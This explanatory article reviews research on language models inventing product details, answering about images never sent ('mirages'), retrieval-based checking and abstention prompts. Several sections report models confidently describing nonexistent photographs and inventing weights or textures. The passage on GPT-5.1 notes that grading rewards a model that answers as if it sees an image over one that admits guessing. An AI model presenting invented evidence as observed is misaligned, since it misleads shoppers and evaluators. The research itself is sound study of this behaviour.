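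The published paper reports a much larger figure, 26.42%, for summaries that changed the sentiment of the original. This figure covers changes in every direction, includes media interviews as well as reviews, and averages over more models. GPT-4o-mini labelled each text as positive, negative or neutral. Its labels matched buyers' star ratings for 92% of 500 test reviews, so some of the changes it detected were probably labelling errors.

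A summary can change a review's sentiment without inventing an attribute. It can become more positive just by leaving out complaints, and it can also leave out physical details. One reviewer called a tablet "Very light and attractive" but returned it because it had too little storage. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary kept the return and the storage problem but dropped the remark about weight and looks.

The experiment therefore can't show how buyers respond to a false weight or material. Researchers could test this by showing people two descriptions that differ only in one invented property. A full test would also track real purchases and returns, because people may not buy what they say they would, and a buyer can return a "leather" bag that turns out to be canvas.

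### Why there is no general rate

Part of the difficulty is choosing what to count. If a description contains *n* claims and each has a probability *q* of being unsupported, independently of the others, then

share of descriptions with at least one unsupported claim = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a description makes 15 claims and each has an independent 4% chance of being wrong, there is a 46% chance that the description contains at least one error. The same model's error rate could therefore be accurately reported as 4% of claims or 46% of descriptions. A model could also lower its rate per claim by copying more facts from the product record while still inventing as many as before.

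The result also depends on what a claim is checked against. If the replica Gucci bag really did hold 8 litres, the capacity claim would still fail CARTBench's check, because nothing in the material supported it, but it would pass ShoppingComp's check if the judge found the figure on a website. Neither method can establish whether a claim about an unrecorded property is true. A language model acting as judge can't smell a shampoo or feel a towel, so it can only compare a sensory claim with what someone has written. A test that counts only provably false claims will therefore miss many invented sensory details.

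Many shopping benchmarks don't fully check the claims models make about products. Dai and colleagues compared CARTBench with seven earlier benchmarks and credited only three, including ShoppingComp and RealWorldShop, with fully checking whether evidence supports those claims. On some of the others, a model that picks the right bag can score well even if it describes the lining incorrectly.

Test cases also contain gaps and complications in proportions that the researchers choose. In *Machine Bullshit*, for example, a third of the product records lacked the relevant field by design. For a single question about a product, the rate in a real shop would depend on two things:

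rate of invention = (share of questions that the record can't answer) × (share of those that the model answers anyway)

If a model invents an answer to 20% of the questions that its records can't settle, it will invent answers to 1% of all questions in a shop where 5% are like that, and to 10% in a shop where half are. A test with fixed cases can estimate how often the model invents an answer to such questions, but how common they are depends on how complete the shop's records are and what its customers ask.

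None of these studies sampled answers that shoppers received from a working store, so they can't give a rate for live shops. Measuring that rate would take a random sample of real answers, the exact records the model had at the time, and a separate label for each claim, so that claims about colour, weight and smell are counted separately from those about price and stock. Retailers that run shopping assistants are in the best position to do this because they have both the conversations and the product data.

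## Does training on images cure the problem?

Most leading models have now been trained on images as well as text. This could teach them more about kinds of things, such as how rough a pineapple's skin is, and could stop them from describing a particular object that nobody has shown them. In tests, the gains in general knowledge are small. Image-trained models also often describe pictures that nobody attached.

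### Four models and their image-trained versions

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, tested 30 models on knowledge that people get through their senses and bodies. They use "visual grounding" to mean training that links words to images. All the questions used only words, so text-only models could answer them too.

The main test, PerceptualQA, has 1,400 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Of these, 1,000 are about vision, and 100 each are about hearing, touch, taste and smell. The touch questions cover weight, hardness and temperature as well as texture, for example which of four fruits has the roughest skin. The vision questions often require the model to work something out, such as the shape a rectangle makes when folded in half.

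The most useful results come from four pairs of models. In each pair, developers built the image-trained model on the text-only one, so the two share much of their training.

| Text-only model → image-trained version | All questions | Visual questions | Other senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.6 | 38.3% → 41.6% | 32.6% → 35.3% | 52.4% → 57.6% |
| Mistral-7B → LLaVA-1.6 | 43.0% → 45.6% | 31.4% → 35.9% | 71.9% → 70.0% |
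| Qwen2-7B → Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.4% → 51.0% | 39.9% → 41.7% | 73.1% → 74.3% |
| Qwen2-72B → Qwen2-VL-72B | 62.3% → 63.9% | 52.8% → 54.5% | 86.3% → 87.5% |

The average gain was 2.32 percentage points, which Yang and colleagues describe as no clear advantage. The image-trained model scored higher in all four pairs, so image training may have helped a little. But the image-trained models also differed in other ways. Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, had been trained to follow instructions, unlike the Qwen2-7B in the table.

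The text-only Qwen2-72B scored 86.3% on questions about senses other than sight, and people scored 88%. Text had already taught the model nearly everything these questions could measure. Both models in that pair were much weaker on the visual questions, where people scored 85.2%. The hardest of these involved rotating, folding or cutting shapes, or working out the positions of body parts. Yang and colleagues suggest that captioned still pictures teach surface features but not this kind of reasoning.

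The second test compared the models' internal representations of 349 sensory adjectives. A model passed an item if it represented a word as closer to its synonym than to its antonym, for example "small" as closer to "little" than to "big". Image training again made little difference in the newer pairs. The text-only BERT scored highest, at 72.2%, while its image-trained counterpart, VisualBERT, scored 64.2%. This test is less relevant to product descriptions because many failures involved words with similar spellings, such as "sugarless" and "sugary".

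Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that visual training brought models' ratings of words closer to people's on visual scales. Two differences in design could explain the conflicting results. Xu and colleagues compared separately developed models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which differ in much more than images. They also asked how strongly a word relates to sight, which requires no mental folding or rotation. The matched pairs are better evidence about the effect of images alone, but they are small or medium-sized open models from 2024 or earlier. Image training may do more for a model that learns from images and text together from the start.

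### Questions about pictures that nobody sent

Better general knowledge would not tell a model what is in a missing photograph. In *Mirage*, a preprint from Stanford University, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when images are missing. They wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, birds, handwriting and circuit diagrams, and sent them to models without the images or any warning that the images were missing.

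The models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they answered more than 60% of the time as though they could see an image. The University of Virginia's *mirage lesson plan*, a second-hand source, lists rates of 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1.

The answers were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and the size of a crowd as 98 people. When asked to name a plant, it answered fiddle-leaf fig and described the leaves as large, green and leathery, so it invented a texture as well as a species. GPT-5 labelled a non-existent tissue sample as kidney, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the same sample as heart muscle.

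Asadi and colleagues distinguish these answers from ordinary hallucinations, in which a model gets a detail of a real image wrong, such as adding a zip to a photographed bag. If a model describes a bag when nobody sent a photograph, it is wrong about the whole situation, even if a detail happens to match the real bag.

The wording of the request strongly affected how often models invented visual evidence. To keep a model close to the evidence, evaluations often instruct it to base its statements on "the visual evidence in the data". When the researchers added this instruction, most models' rates of invention rose to between 90% and 100%.

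The researchers saw fewer mirages in the companies' own chat apps than through the interfaces for software developers, but adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" produced similar rates in both. A shop's software could easily cause the same problem by marking a customer's message as having a photograph attached when the upload had failed.

GPT-5 marked the answers by checking whether each one mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The researchers counted every other answer as a mirage, including any that gave confident general information without describing a picture. The published examples show that the behaviour is real, but this rule probably affected the exact percentages.

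### GPT-5.1 does worse when it knows it is guessing

Models can also score well on image tests without the images. The table shows results for GPT-5.1 on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues report how many questions it answered correctly without images, and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

| Benchmark | With images | Without images | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
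| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% |

Random guessing would score about 20% on the first two benchmarks and 25% on the third, so luck explains only part of these scores. The rest may come from general knowledge, clues in the wording, or test questions that leaked into the training data.

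The researchers then ran GPT-5.1 without images in two ways. In "mirage mode", they left the original instructions unchanged, including the references to an image. In "guess mode", they added that the image had been removed and told the model to take its best guess and explain its choice. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. Across 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, mirage mode did better in 23, guess mode in five, and they tied in two.

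This is surprising because the model had the same information about each question both times. Asadi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 guesses cautiously when told the image is missing, but uses hidden patterns in the questions when it answers as if it had one. But the added instruction told the model the image was missing, asked it to guess and asked for a reason, and any of these could have changed its answers. The researchers also compared the two modes on only one model.

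If the pattern holds for other models, right-or-wrong grading would also give a higher score to a model that answers as if it can see than to one that labels its answers as guesses. A developer who chose models by these scores would then favour the first model.

To show how much the questions alone can reveal, the researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed the leading image-capable models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Marcus endorses the preprint in his reply, *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, and takes this result as a sign that "something is deeply wrong". The result counts most against the benchmark, whose questions evidently reveal many of the answers, and does not show that the image-capable models ignored the X-rays.

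Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images or that every high score is invalid. They say their account of why mirages happen is an inference that future work should test by examining and changing models' internals.

### Why ordinary image training allows mirages

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer a mathematical explanation. During ordinary image training, a model sees a picture and a question and learns to predict the answer. If the question alone makes the answer easy to predict, a model that ignores the picture does almost as well as one that looks at it. For the best possible model of each type,

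extra prediction error from ignoring the image = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The right-hand side is the amount of information that the image adds once the model knows the question.

Suppose that 90% of the bananas in a training set are yellow and 10% are green, and that each photograph shows the colour clearly. Using the photograph then reduces uncertainty about a banana's colour by an average of 0.47 bits. If handbags came equally often in eight colours, the reduction for a handbag would be 3 bits. Training therefore rewards a model much more for using the photograph when the question is about a handbag's colour than when it is about a banana's.

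The formula applies when a picture is present. According to Ahmed and colleagues, ordinary training data contains no questions with missing or mismatched pictures, so training never penalises a model for answering them. If the model fills the gap by imagining what usually accompanies such a question, then

p(answer | question, no image) = the average of p(answer | question, image) over the images that the question makes likely

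Such a model would give the colour of a typical photographed mug if asked about a mug in a photograph that failed to upload. The formula fits the mirage examples, but it rests on an assumption the researchers did not prove about how models answer when the image is missing.

Researchers tested the effect of different training examples on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. They gave it questions with a black image, a wrong image from the same field (such as another X-ray), or an image from an unrelated field. Before any extra training, the model answered as though the image supported the question in 44.7% of these cases. Further training of the usual kind, on questions with the correct images, raised that figure to 96.4%. The model became worse at noticing irrelevant images even though its accuracy on correct images improved from 49.0% to 56.2%.

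The images may not have been the only cause, because the training could also have taught the model to give direct answers. Instructing the original model to answer directly raised its mirage rate to 89.9%.

Training the model to refuse questions paired with black images eliminated mirages on those images, but the model still answered 91.6% of questions paired with wrong images. Adding both kinds of wrong image to the training reduced the overall mirage rate to 6.1%, but the model then failed to answer 22.2% of questions paired with the correct image.

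### Blank and wrong pictures in later models

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including the later Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3. Unlike in the related Stanford test, the models always received an image with each question, which was either the right one, a black one, a wrong one from the same field or one from another field. Three of the researchers also worked on the training study by Ahmed and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent.

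The published mirage rates, from 57.3% to 75.0%, are shares of all questions. A quarter of the questions had the right image, so even a model that never declined could not exceed 75%. Multiplying them by 4/3 gives the rates for questions with a blank or wrong image.

| Model | Published rate | Rate for blank or wrong images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.3% | 76.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.9% | 91.9% |
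| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 96.8% |

These rates are probably too high. As in the Stanford test, a language model judged only whether each answer expressed uncertainty. If a question asked about a brain scan and the tested model confidently described the chest X-ray it had received, the answer would count as a mirage even though it was based on the image.

Ahmed and colleagues checked two automated judges against human labels. One judge received only the answer, and the other also received a caption of the image shown to the model. Human labelers confirmed 48.3% of the mirages reported by the first judge and 60.4% of those reported by the second. Each judge caught about 96% of the mirages that people identified. The check used different models from those in the table, so its figures cannot correct the table's rates, but it shows that automated judges can greatly overcount mirages.

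Even with the caption, the second judge found mirage rates from 45.0% to 88.2% across ten open models on blank and wrong images. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate fell as models got larger, from 45.0% with 7 billion parameters to 38.6% with 32 billion and 28.1% with 72 billion. The 7-billion version was more likely to answer about a black image (73.9%) than about a wrong image from the same field (37.5%), perhaps because a wrong image contains visible details that don't fit the question.

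### Looking for mirages inside the model

A model might also rely on an imagined picture when a real one is present. The answer alone would not reveal this, because a good guess can produce the same sentence as careful use of the image. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this reliance in the internal activity of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3 family.

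They first needed examples of both kinds of behaviour, so they ran each question with its image and again without it. If the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled the answer it gave with the image "mirage-like", because the image had apparently made no difference. If the model said it could not answer without the image, they labelled the answer it gave with the image "non-mirage-like".

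Different questions use different vocabulary, which could reveal the labels. So the researchers had another model rephrase each question four times and looked for cases where the rephrasing alone changed the label. This gave them pairs of answers about the same image and nearly the same question, one with each label.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that tries to predict a label from a model's internal numbers. The main one computes

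p(mirage-like) = σ(w · h + b)

where *h* is the list of internal numbers at one layer, *w* and *b* are values that the probe learns, and σ turns the result into a probability. A second version uses the change in the internal numbers when the image is added. For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier that saw only the words of the answers. Guessing would give 50% for the probes.

| What the classifier used | Ovis, radiology questions | Ovis, all questions | Qwen, radiology questions | Qwen, all questions |
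|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the answer | 61.9% | 64.9% | 59.1% | 52.2% |
| Internal activity with the image | 75.0% | 72.2% | 72.0% | 61.2% |
| Change when the image is added | 97.4% | 91.8% | 96.0% | 77.4% |

The probes did better than the comparison classifier, so the internal activity contains some information about the labels that the wording does not. The highest scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the labels came from comparing answers with and without the image, and a probe that makes the same comparison has a built-in advantage. The second row is better evidence, and its margin over the wording alone is moderate.

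Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two causes. Some come from a "spurious image", where the model forms something like a false picture internally and answers from it. Others come from a "textual bias", where the model answers from patterns in the text without using visual information. Their reason is that the probes worked best on the radiology questions, which seldom give away the answer. A language model classified 98% of the radiology questions that produced mirages as ones a person would need the image to answer, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA.

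One of their tests did not support this explanation. If the two causes had lowered the probes' accuracy on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, separating the questions that need an image from those that don't should have raised it, but it stayed around 60%. The researchers respond that people and models may need images for different questions.

Ahmed and colleagues present the two causes as a hypothesis and describe their evidence as correlational. They did not change the model's internal activity to see whether mirages stopped, whereas Ferrando and colleagues did intervene on the features for familiar names. Ahmed and colleagues add that the distinction between the two causes may not matter for training, because the ordinary objective penalises neither.

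### When the object is not what the model expects

A model can misdescribe an unusual object even when given an accurate photograph of it. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that models shown an altered version of a familiar object tend to describe its usual features. For example, if someone adds a fourth stripe to a famous three-stripe logo, a model may still count three.

Here a general fact overrides evidence about the particular object. The model has learned how many stripes the logo normally has, and that number is right for almost every genuine picture. Ordinary tests seldom expose the problem because, when an object looks as expected, a model can answer correctly from memory without using the image.

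The consequences for product descriptions could be serious, because sellers often photograph an item to show how it differs from others of its kind. If a mug has two handles or a replica bag has a misspelt logo, the buyer needs the description to include that detail. A simple test would be to edit one feature of a product photograph and ask the model to describe each version.

### What a photograph leaves open

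Even if the photograph uploads properly and the model examines it carefully, many physical properties would remain uncertain, because a photograph records only the light that reached the camera from one direction.

Size is a good example. For a simple camera,

height in the image = focal length × real height / distance

A 10 cm mug photographed from 50 cm away looks as tall as a 12 cm mug of the same shape photographed from 60 cm. The larger mug would hold about 73% more, since volume grows with the cube of height (1.2³ ≈ 1.73). A coin or a ruler beside the mug could show its height, but wall thickness would still affect how much it holds and weighs.

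| Property | What an ordinary photograph may show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Apparent size and likely material | Density, hidden parts, thickness of the walls |
| Smell | A scent named on the label | How the product actually smells, and how strongly |
| Feel | Weave, shine, visible roughness | Softness, stiffness, stickiness |
| Temperature | Steam, frost or a red glow | The temperature of most objects |
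| Material | Grain, sheen, wear | Coatings, fibre content, good imitations |
| Scale | Proportions | Real dimensions, unless something in view has a known size |

Even colour, which a photograph shows best, depends partly on the lighting. A white towel under a warm lamp can produce the same colours in an image as a cream towel in daylight.

General knowledge narrows these gaps only to a typical range, for a person looking at the photograph as much as for a model.

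Printed words in a photograph can support claims about material that the model could not verify from an object's appearance. If the picture shows a bag's care label that reads "60% polyurethane", the model has a source for what the bag is made of, but the claim is only as reliable as the label and the model's reading of it.

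## How much do retrieval and checking against product data help?

A shop's product record can give a model a written source for a bag's weight, size and colour, just as a care label does for its material. With *retrieval*, the shop can put that record in the model's input and tell the model to write only from it, then check the finished text against the record. This works well for properties in the record, but models often invent the ones that are missing. Automatic checks can catch these inventions, though in long descriptions most of their warnings may be false alarms.

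### From product record to published sentence

Suppose a pottery sells a mug in two sizes and a shopper asks how much the small one weighs. The shop's software searches the product database and copies the matching record into the model's input. The model then writes an answer, with instructions to use only that record. Next, a checker splits the answer into claims and looks for each one in the record. The checker may be another language model or a simple text-matching program. If it finds no support for a claim, the software can delete the claim, reword it or send it to a person.

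Errors can enter at every step, and the final check does not catch all of them.

| What goes wrong | What the shopper reads | Does a check against the record catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The search returns the record for the large mug | The large mug's weight | No, unless it also compares product numbers |
| The record has no weight and the model supplies one | An invented weight | Yes, if the checker works |
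| The potter typed 530 g instead of 350 g | 530 g | No |
| The model confuses the mug's weight with its weight when packed | A weight that is too high | Only if it tells the two fields apart |

The software would approve both the large mug's weight and the mistyped weight, because the source fully supports them. It would also approve the claim that a towel is soft when the seller falsely says so.

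For missing fields, a checker adds a factor to the earlier formula for the rate of invention:

share of answers that reach shoppers with an invented value = rate of invention × (1 − *d*)

where *d* is the share of inventions that the checker catches. If 6% of all answers contain an invented value, a checker that catches 90% of them reduces this to 0.6%. Most of the research concerns the model and the checker, although a shop can also reduce inventions by filling in its records.

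### When the retrieved text does not contain the answer

Giving a model something to read can make it less likely to decline to answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied this with general-knowledge questions. It calls retrieved text *sufficient* if it contains enough information for a plausible answer, even a false one, so a record with the mistyped weight would count. Text that supports several answers without a way to choose between them is insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris", for example, doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A page that lists both mugs but gives one unlabelled weight is insufficient for the same reason.

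The researchers took 1,452 questions from three existing datasets and had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether the text for each one was sufficient. On 115 difficult cases that people had labelled, it was right 93% of the time. Insufficient text was common, affecting 55.4% of the questions in one dataset whose questions require several facts.

Models declined less often when they had retrieved text than when they had none.

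| Model | Declined without retrieved text | Declined with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this decrease is desirable, since the text did answer many of the questions. But when it didn't, models tended to give wrong answers more often than they declined, especially if the question required several facts. Claude declined more often than the other two in these cases, but it gave fewer correct answers. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text may make a model more confident. They did not test this explanation, which would require comparing irrelevant text with no text.

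Better retrieval would not remove every error, because models also gave some wrong answers when the text contained enough information to answer correctly. They sometimes failed to combine the facts it provided.

With insufficient text, the models were still right 35% to 62% of the time. They had learned many of the answers in training and could guess others, such as whether the United States would have a total eclipse that year. Making a model decline whenever the text is insufficient would lose these correct answers, so the researchers advise against it. They combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of whether it was right, and withheld the answers most likely to be wrong by this combined measure. In the best case, this raised accuracy on the remaining questions by over 10% compared with using the model's estimate alone. In another case, it made no difference.

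A blanket rule that the model must decline whenever the product record lacks the answer makes more sense for the weight of a handmade mug. The model probably didn't learn that weight in training, and a guess in grams is much less likely to be right than a guess between yes and no. The shop would therefore lose few correct answers by applying the rule.

These models date from 2024, but the newer ones in CARTBench also went beyond their product records when a decisive fact was unknown.

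### Homes described from their data

A model has more freedom when writing an advertisement than when answering a direct question. Yang's University of Chicago doctoral thesis, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), describes AI Realtor, a system that writes property descriptions from data on the listings site Zillow, including price, floor area and number of rooms. A neural network predicts which selling points, such as "bright room", fit the home. The system then selects those that matter to the particular buyer or are rare among similar homes, and a language model writes the description.

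About 100 Illinois residents who knew the Chicago housing market compared pairs of descriptions without knowing who or what had written them. AI Realtor's descriptions had a 70% win rate against those by human estate agents. One participant praised its "more evocative and sensory language", the kind of writing that gives a model the most opportunities to invent.

To measure accuracy, Yang had GPT-4o extract the price, floor area, number of bedrooms and number of bathrooms from each description, and compared them with the data. The score was

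faithfulness = (checked facts stated correctly) / (checked facts mentioned)

A separate score covered the address and Zillow's "home insights", short tags such as "Lake views" and "Open floor plan". GPT-4o graded these from 0 to 10 because a description can word them in different ways. Human evaluators then repeated both checks.

GPT-4o and the human evaluators both scored AI Realtor higher than the human agents on the four exact facts. In GPT-4o's check, AI Realtor also did better than a model fine-tuned on agents' descriptions. AI Realtor and the human agents had similar scores on the address and tags, although GPT-4o and the human evaluators ranked the systems differently.

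Yang traces the agents' lower scores to vague figures rather than made-up rooms. For example, "nearly 2,000" square feet for a home of 1,828 overstates the area by about 9%, and the check accepted only the exact number. Yang calls it debatable whether such rounding is hallucination, but some participants complained about it. AI Realtor usually gave the exact figure, probably because it tended to copy from its input. Fine-tuning on agents' texts seems to have weakened that tendency. A shop that fine-tunes a model on its old product copy could have the same problem, because the model may learn the copywriters' imprecision with numbers along with their style.

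The four-fact score also leaves out most of what a writer could invent. A description with the right price, area and room counts scores 100% even if it invents a sea breeze. The tags cover more details, but GPT-4o was told to count a description as a good match if it got "a significant subset" of them right, so an invented detail would not necessarily lower the score.

One description in the thesis shows how a model can garble a fact that its source probably contained. Without AI Realtor's extra modules, GPT-4o advertised a house with a "rare, close-to-an-Olympic-sized swimming pool bonus". The fine-tuned model's description says the same house is close to a park with an Olympic-sized pool. GPT-4o apparently confused the house's distance from the pool with the pool's size. The participant who compared the two descriptions preferred GPT-4o's because it was longer.

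The predicted selling points create a further risk. The network learned them from Zillow data and from agents' descriptions of other homes, and its predictions were right about 69% of the time. When it predicts "bright room" for a new listing, it is guessing from the data, and nobody has checked the light. The system then adds the guess to the writing model's input, so a checker that compared the finished text with that input would find support for "bright" even though the original record had none. A shop can avoid this by storing predictions separately from recorded facts and checking claims only against the facts.

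### An agent that must consult the catalogue

AI Realtor starts with the data for one home, whereas a shopping assistant first has to find the right product. *RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests shopping assistants on a catalogue of 3.28 million real products. Kimi K2.6 plays a shopper who reveals and changes requirements over a conversation, and GPT-5.5 judges the result.

The researchers also built a shopping agent that must trace every specific claim about a product to the latest records it has retrieved. If the shopper changes a requirement, the agent discards evidence it gathered for the old one. A component called FabricationGuard rewrites unsupported claims as uncertain statements before the reply is sent. For example, it might change "This mug weighs 350 g" to "The listing doesn't give a weight".

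The researchers removed each part in turn to see what it contributed. They counted a session as successful if it ended in a workable purchase decision backed by evidence.

| System | Successful sessions | Recommendation accuracy (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 82% | 1.31 |
| Without the catalogue retriever | 65% | 1.09 |
| Without the three guards | 68% | 1.26 |
| The agent's language model alone | 65% | 1.09 |
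| GPT-5 | 71% | 1.41 |

Removing the retriever reduced both success and accuracy, which is good evidence that the retriever helps the agent recommend suitable products. It is much weaker evidence that the retriever reduces invention, because "recommendation accuracy" combines whether the product suits the shopper with whether the statements about it are true and supported by evidence. An agent could lose points for suggesting a kettle that is too large, even if it described the kettle accurately.

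The effect of FabricationGuard is also unclear because the researchers removed it together with two other guards, one that limits repeated searches and one that blocks recommendations that conflict with the shopper's latest requirements. Removing all three lowered the success rate from 82% to 68%, but either of the other two could account for much of that drop. Accuracy fell by only 0.05. GPT-5, with the same search tools but none of the agent's modules, scored higher on accuracy than the full agent but completed fewer sessions successfully.

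Yang and colleagues could measure how FabricationGuard affects invention by removing it alone and counting unsupported claims with and without it. The test would still not cover outdated records, because prices and stock never change in its fixed copy of the catalogue.

### Amazon's two-phase detector

Two years earlier, Amazon researchers Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had measured detection more directly in *Hallucination Detection in LLM-enriched Product Listings*. They tested a way to check listings after a language model had shortened their titles and filled in missing fields. They counted any value that the original listing did not support as a hallucination, even if it was true.

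Having a language model check every value would be expensive for a site that sells billions of products, so the detector begins with cheap text matching. In one listing, a model filled in the brand as "Lilly Pulitzer", and the value passed because those words appeared in the original title. The model also gave the size as "12inchx10inch". Text matching found no support for this, so in a second phase Anthropic's Claude 2 compared the value with the listing and confirmed that it was unsupported.

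The researchers tested 14 matching methods on 2,765 short values, such as colours, and on 12,126 longer texts from three fields, which averaged 17, 91 and 138 words. Some methods looked for identical words, while others accepted similar spellings or meanings. Experts had already marked the unsupported ones among the values and texts.

*Precision* is the share of the detector's warnings that are right, and *recall* is the share of unsupported values that it finds. F1 combines the two into one score. Amazon kept its targets secret and published only ratios to them, so 1.00 means that a result exactly met its target. These are the results for exact word matching:

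| Measure | Short values | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Precision after matching | 1.05 | 0.23 |
| Recall after matching | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| Share of values sent to Claude 2 | 7.4% | 12.5% |
| F1 after matching | 1.07 | 0.36 |
| F1 after Claude 2's check, with the best prompt | 1.09 | 0.37 |

The detector met its targets on short values, and matching alone accounted for most of that performance. On free text, it found enough of the unsupported passages but raised far too many false alarms. The share of free-text warnings that were correct is undisclosed, but it was 0.23 times the target. Since no target can be higher than 100%, at most about 23% of those warnings were correct.

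Using Claude 2 to remove the false alarms hardly improved the free-text score. The best combination of matching method and prompt reached only 0.39 of the F1 target. Adding expert-chosen examples to the prompt helped slightly, but Claude 2 then mostly flagged texts that resembled the examples.

BERTScore, the similarity measure described earlier, failed on both short values and free text. It flagged 48.5% of the short values because it gave low scores to values much shorter than the source. On free text, it flagged only 0.3% and reached about a third of the recall target, because one invented detail hardly lowers the score.

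Claude 2 dates from 2023, and a current model would probably be better at recognising a listed fact that has been reworded. But some of the false alarms came from disagreement about what should count as an invention, and a stronger model can't settle that disagreement by itself.

### A true colour and a sandal for walking

In one of Amazon's examples, a model added a product's colour that the original text did not mention, and the detector flagged it. The product photograph, which was not part of the source, showed that the colour was right. The warning was still correct by the researchers' definition, but the claim would have been supported if the source had included the photograph. In another example, a model stated the number of pockets on a tote bag, and the number was both unsupported and wrong.

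In the third example, the model gave a sandal's recommended use as "Walking". The listing did not mention walking, so the detector flagged the value, and Claude 2 did not remove the warning. The human experts had accepted the value because people generally use sandals for walking, not for running or jumping.

The colour of that product is an item-level property, while suitability for walking is a category-level property of sandals. A detector could require a source for item-level claims and accept category-level claims that nearly everyone would agree with. Jiang and colleagues point out that the boundary isn't fixed, because common sense varies between people and changes over time. A particular item can also be an exception to its kind, such as a sandal made for use in the shower. If a mistake could hurt someone, such as failing to mention a toy's choking hazard, the shop should require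 a source even for claims that seem obvious.

### What a human reviewer can add

Having a person check every warning would quickly become a lot of work for shops. In the Amazon test, exact matching flagged about 1,500 of the 12,126 free texts, and at most about 350 of those warnings could have been right, so a reviewer would have read more than 1,100 false alarms. The same method flagged only about 200 of the 2,765 short values, which were quick to read.

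This is a reason to have the model fill in short fields first, and to check them before it writes a paragraph from them. The paragraph still needs its own check, because a model can add a claim while rewriting approved facts.

Reviewers don't always agree with one another. When Yang had people check whether homes had particular selling points, their agreement was only around 60%, and most of the disagreements were about subjective features such as style. Two careful reviewers could differ over whether a mug is "elegant", but they are more likely to agree on whether the record gives its weight as 350 g.

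A human reviewer who sees only the text and the product record has no more information than the automatic checker. Reviewers help most when they can look at the photographs, call the supplier or pick up the product.

### Properties that nobody recorded

Retrieval can make a model reliable about documented properties if the search finds the right record, the record is correct and the model follows it. If nobody has weighed a mug, retrieval can't supply its weight, and even a perfect checker could only delete a weight the model invented.

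A shop can use the checker's deletions to decide which measurements to make. If the checker keeps removing invented weights from descriptions of mugs, the record needs a weight field. Somebody can weigh the mugs on a kitchen scale and, if capacity is missing too, measure it with a measuring jug.

Softness and smell are harder to record because they depend partly on the person. A shop can still store what somebody reported, such as "the maker describes the scent as cedar" or "four of 30 buyers called this towel scratchy". The record fully supports a model's repeating either statement if the model keeps the attribution. If the model shortens the first to "smells of cedar", it presents the maker's opinion as fact. If it writes "I love the cedar scent", it invents a person who smelled the product, which no entry in the record can support.

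## What happens when models are told or trained not to speculate?

A shop can use a checker to remove an invented scent or weight after the model has written it, or try to prevent the invention by telling the model not to guess. Developers can also train models to decline, or grade them so that wrong answers lose marks. In experiments, adding one line to the prompt made small models decline far more often, but they then withheld most of the answers they would have got right. Training has had similar side effects. Almost all of this evidence comes from trivia, maths and other factual questions, not from product copy.

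### Questions with a missing piece

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 20 models recognise questions they should not answer outright. It includes more than 35,000 such questions. In one, a dog owner with a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give, but doesn't state the dog's weight. A reliable model would ask for the weight, because a dose based on a guess could be badly wrong.

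The questions cover six situations, two of them common in shops. In "underspecified context", the material lacks a detail needed to answer, as when a product record has no weight. In "underspecified intent", the user's meaning is unclear, as when a shopper asks the weight of a mug that comes in two sizes. The other four are false premises, events after the model's training, matters of personal opinion or experience, and questions with no known answer.

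The researchers counted a reply as an abstention if it avoided a definite answer, whether by admitting ignorance, adding a caveat or answering only part of the question. Another language model classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

Results varied widely by dataset. Models abstained on nearly all the questions in one set of known unknowns, but on almost none in MediQ, a set of medical questions. Size made little difference, since Llama 3.1 did about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these scores don't describe the leading models of late 2026.

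### Telling a model that it may decline

Kirichenko and colleagues also wrote a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation) that described situations in which the model should not answer. With this prompt, models abstained more often on unanswerable questions, and the share of their abstentions that were appropriate did not fall significantly.

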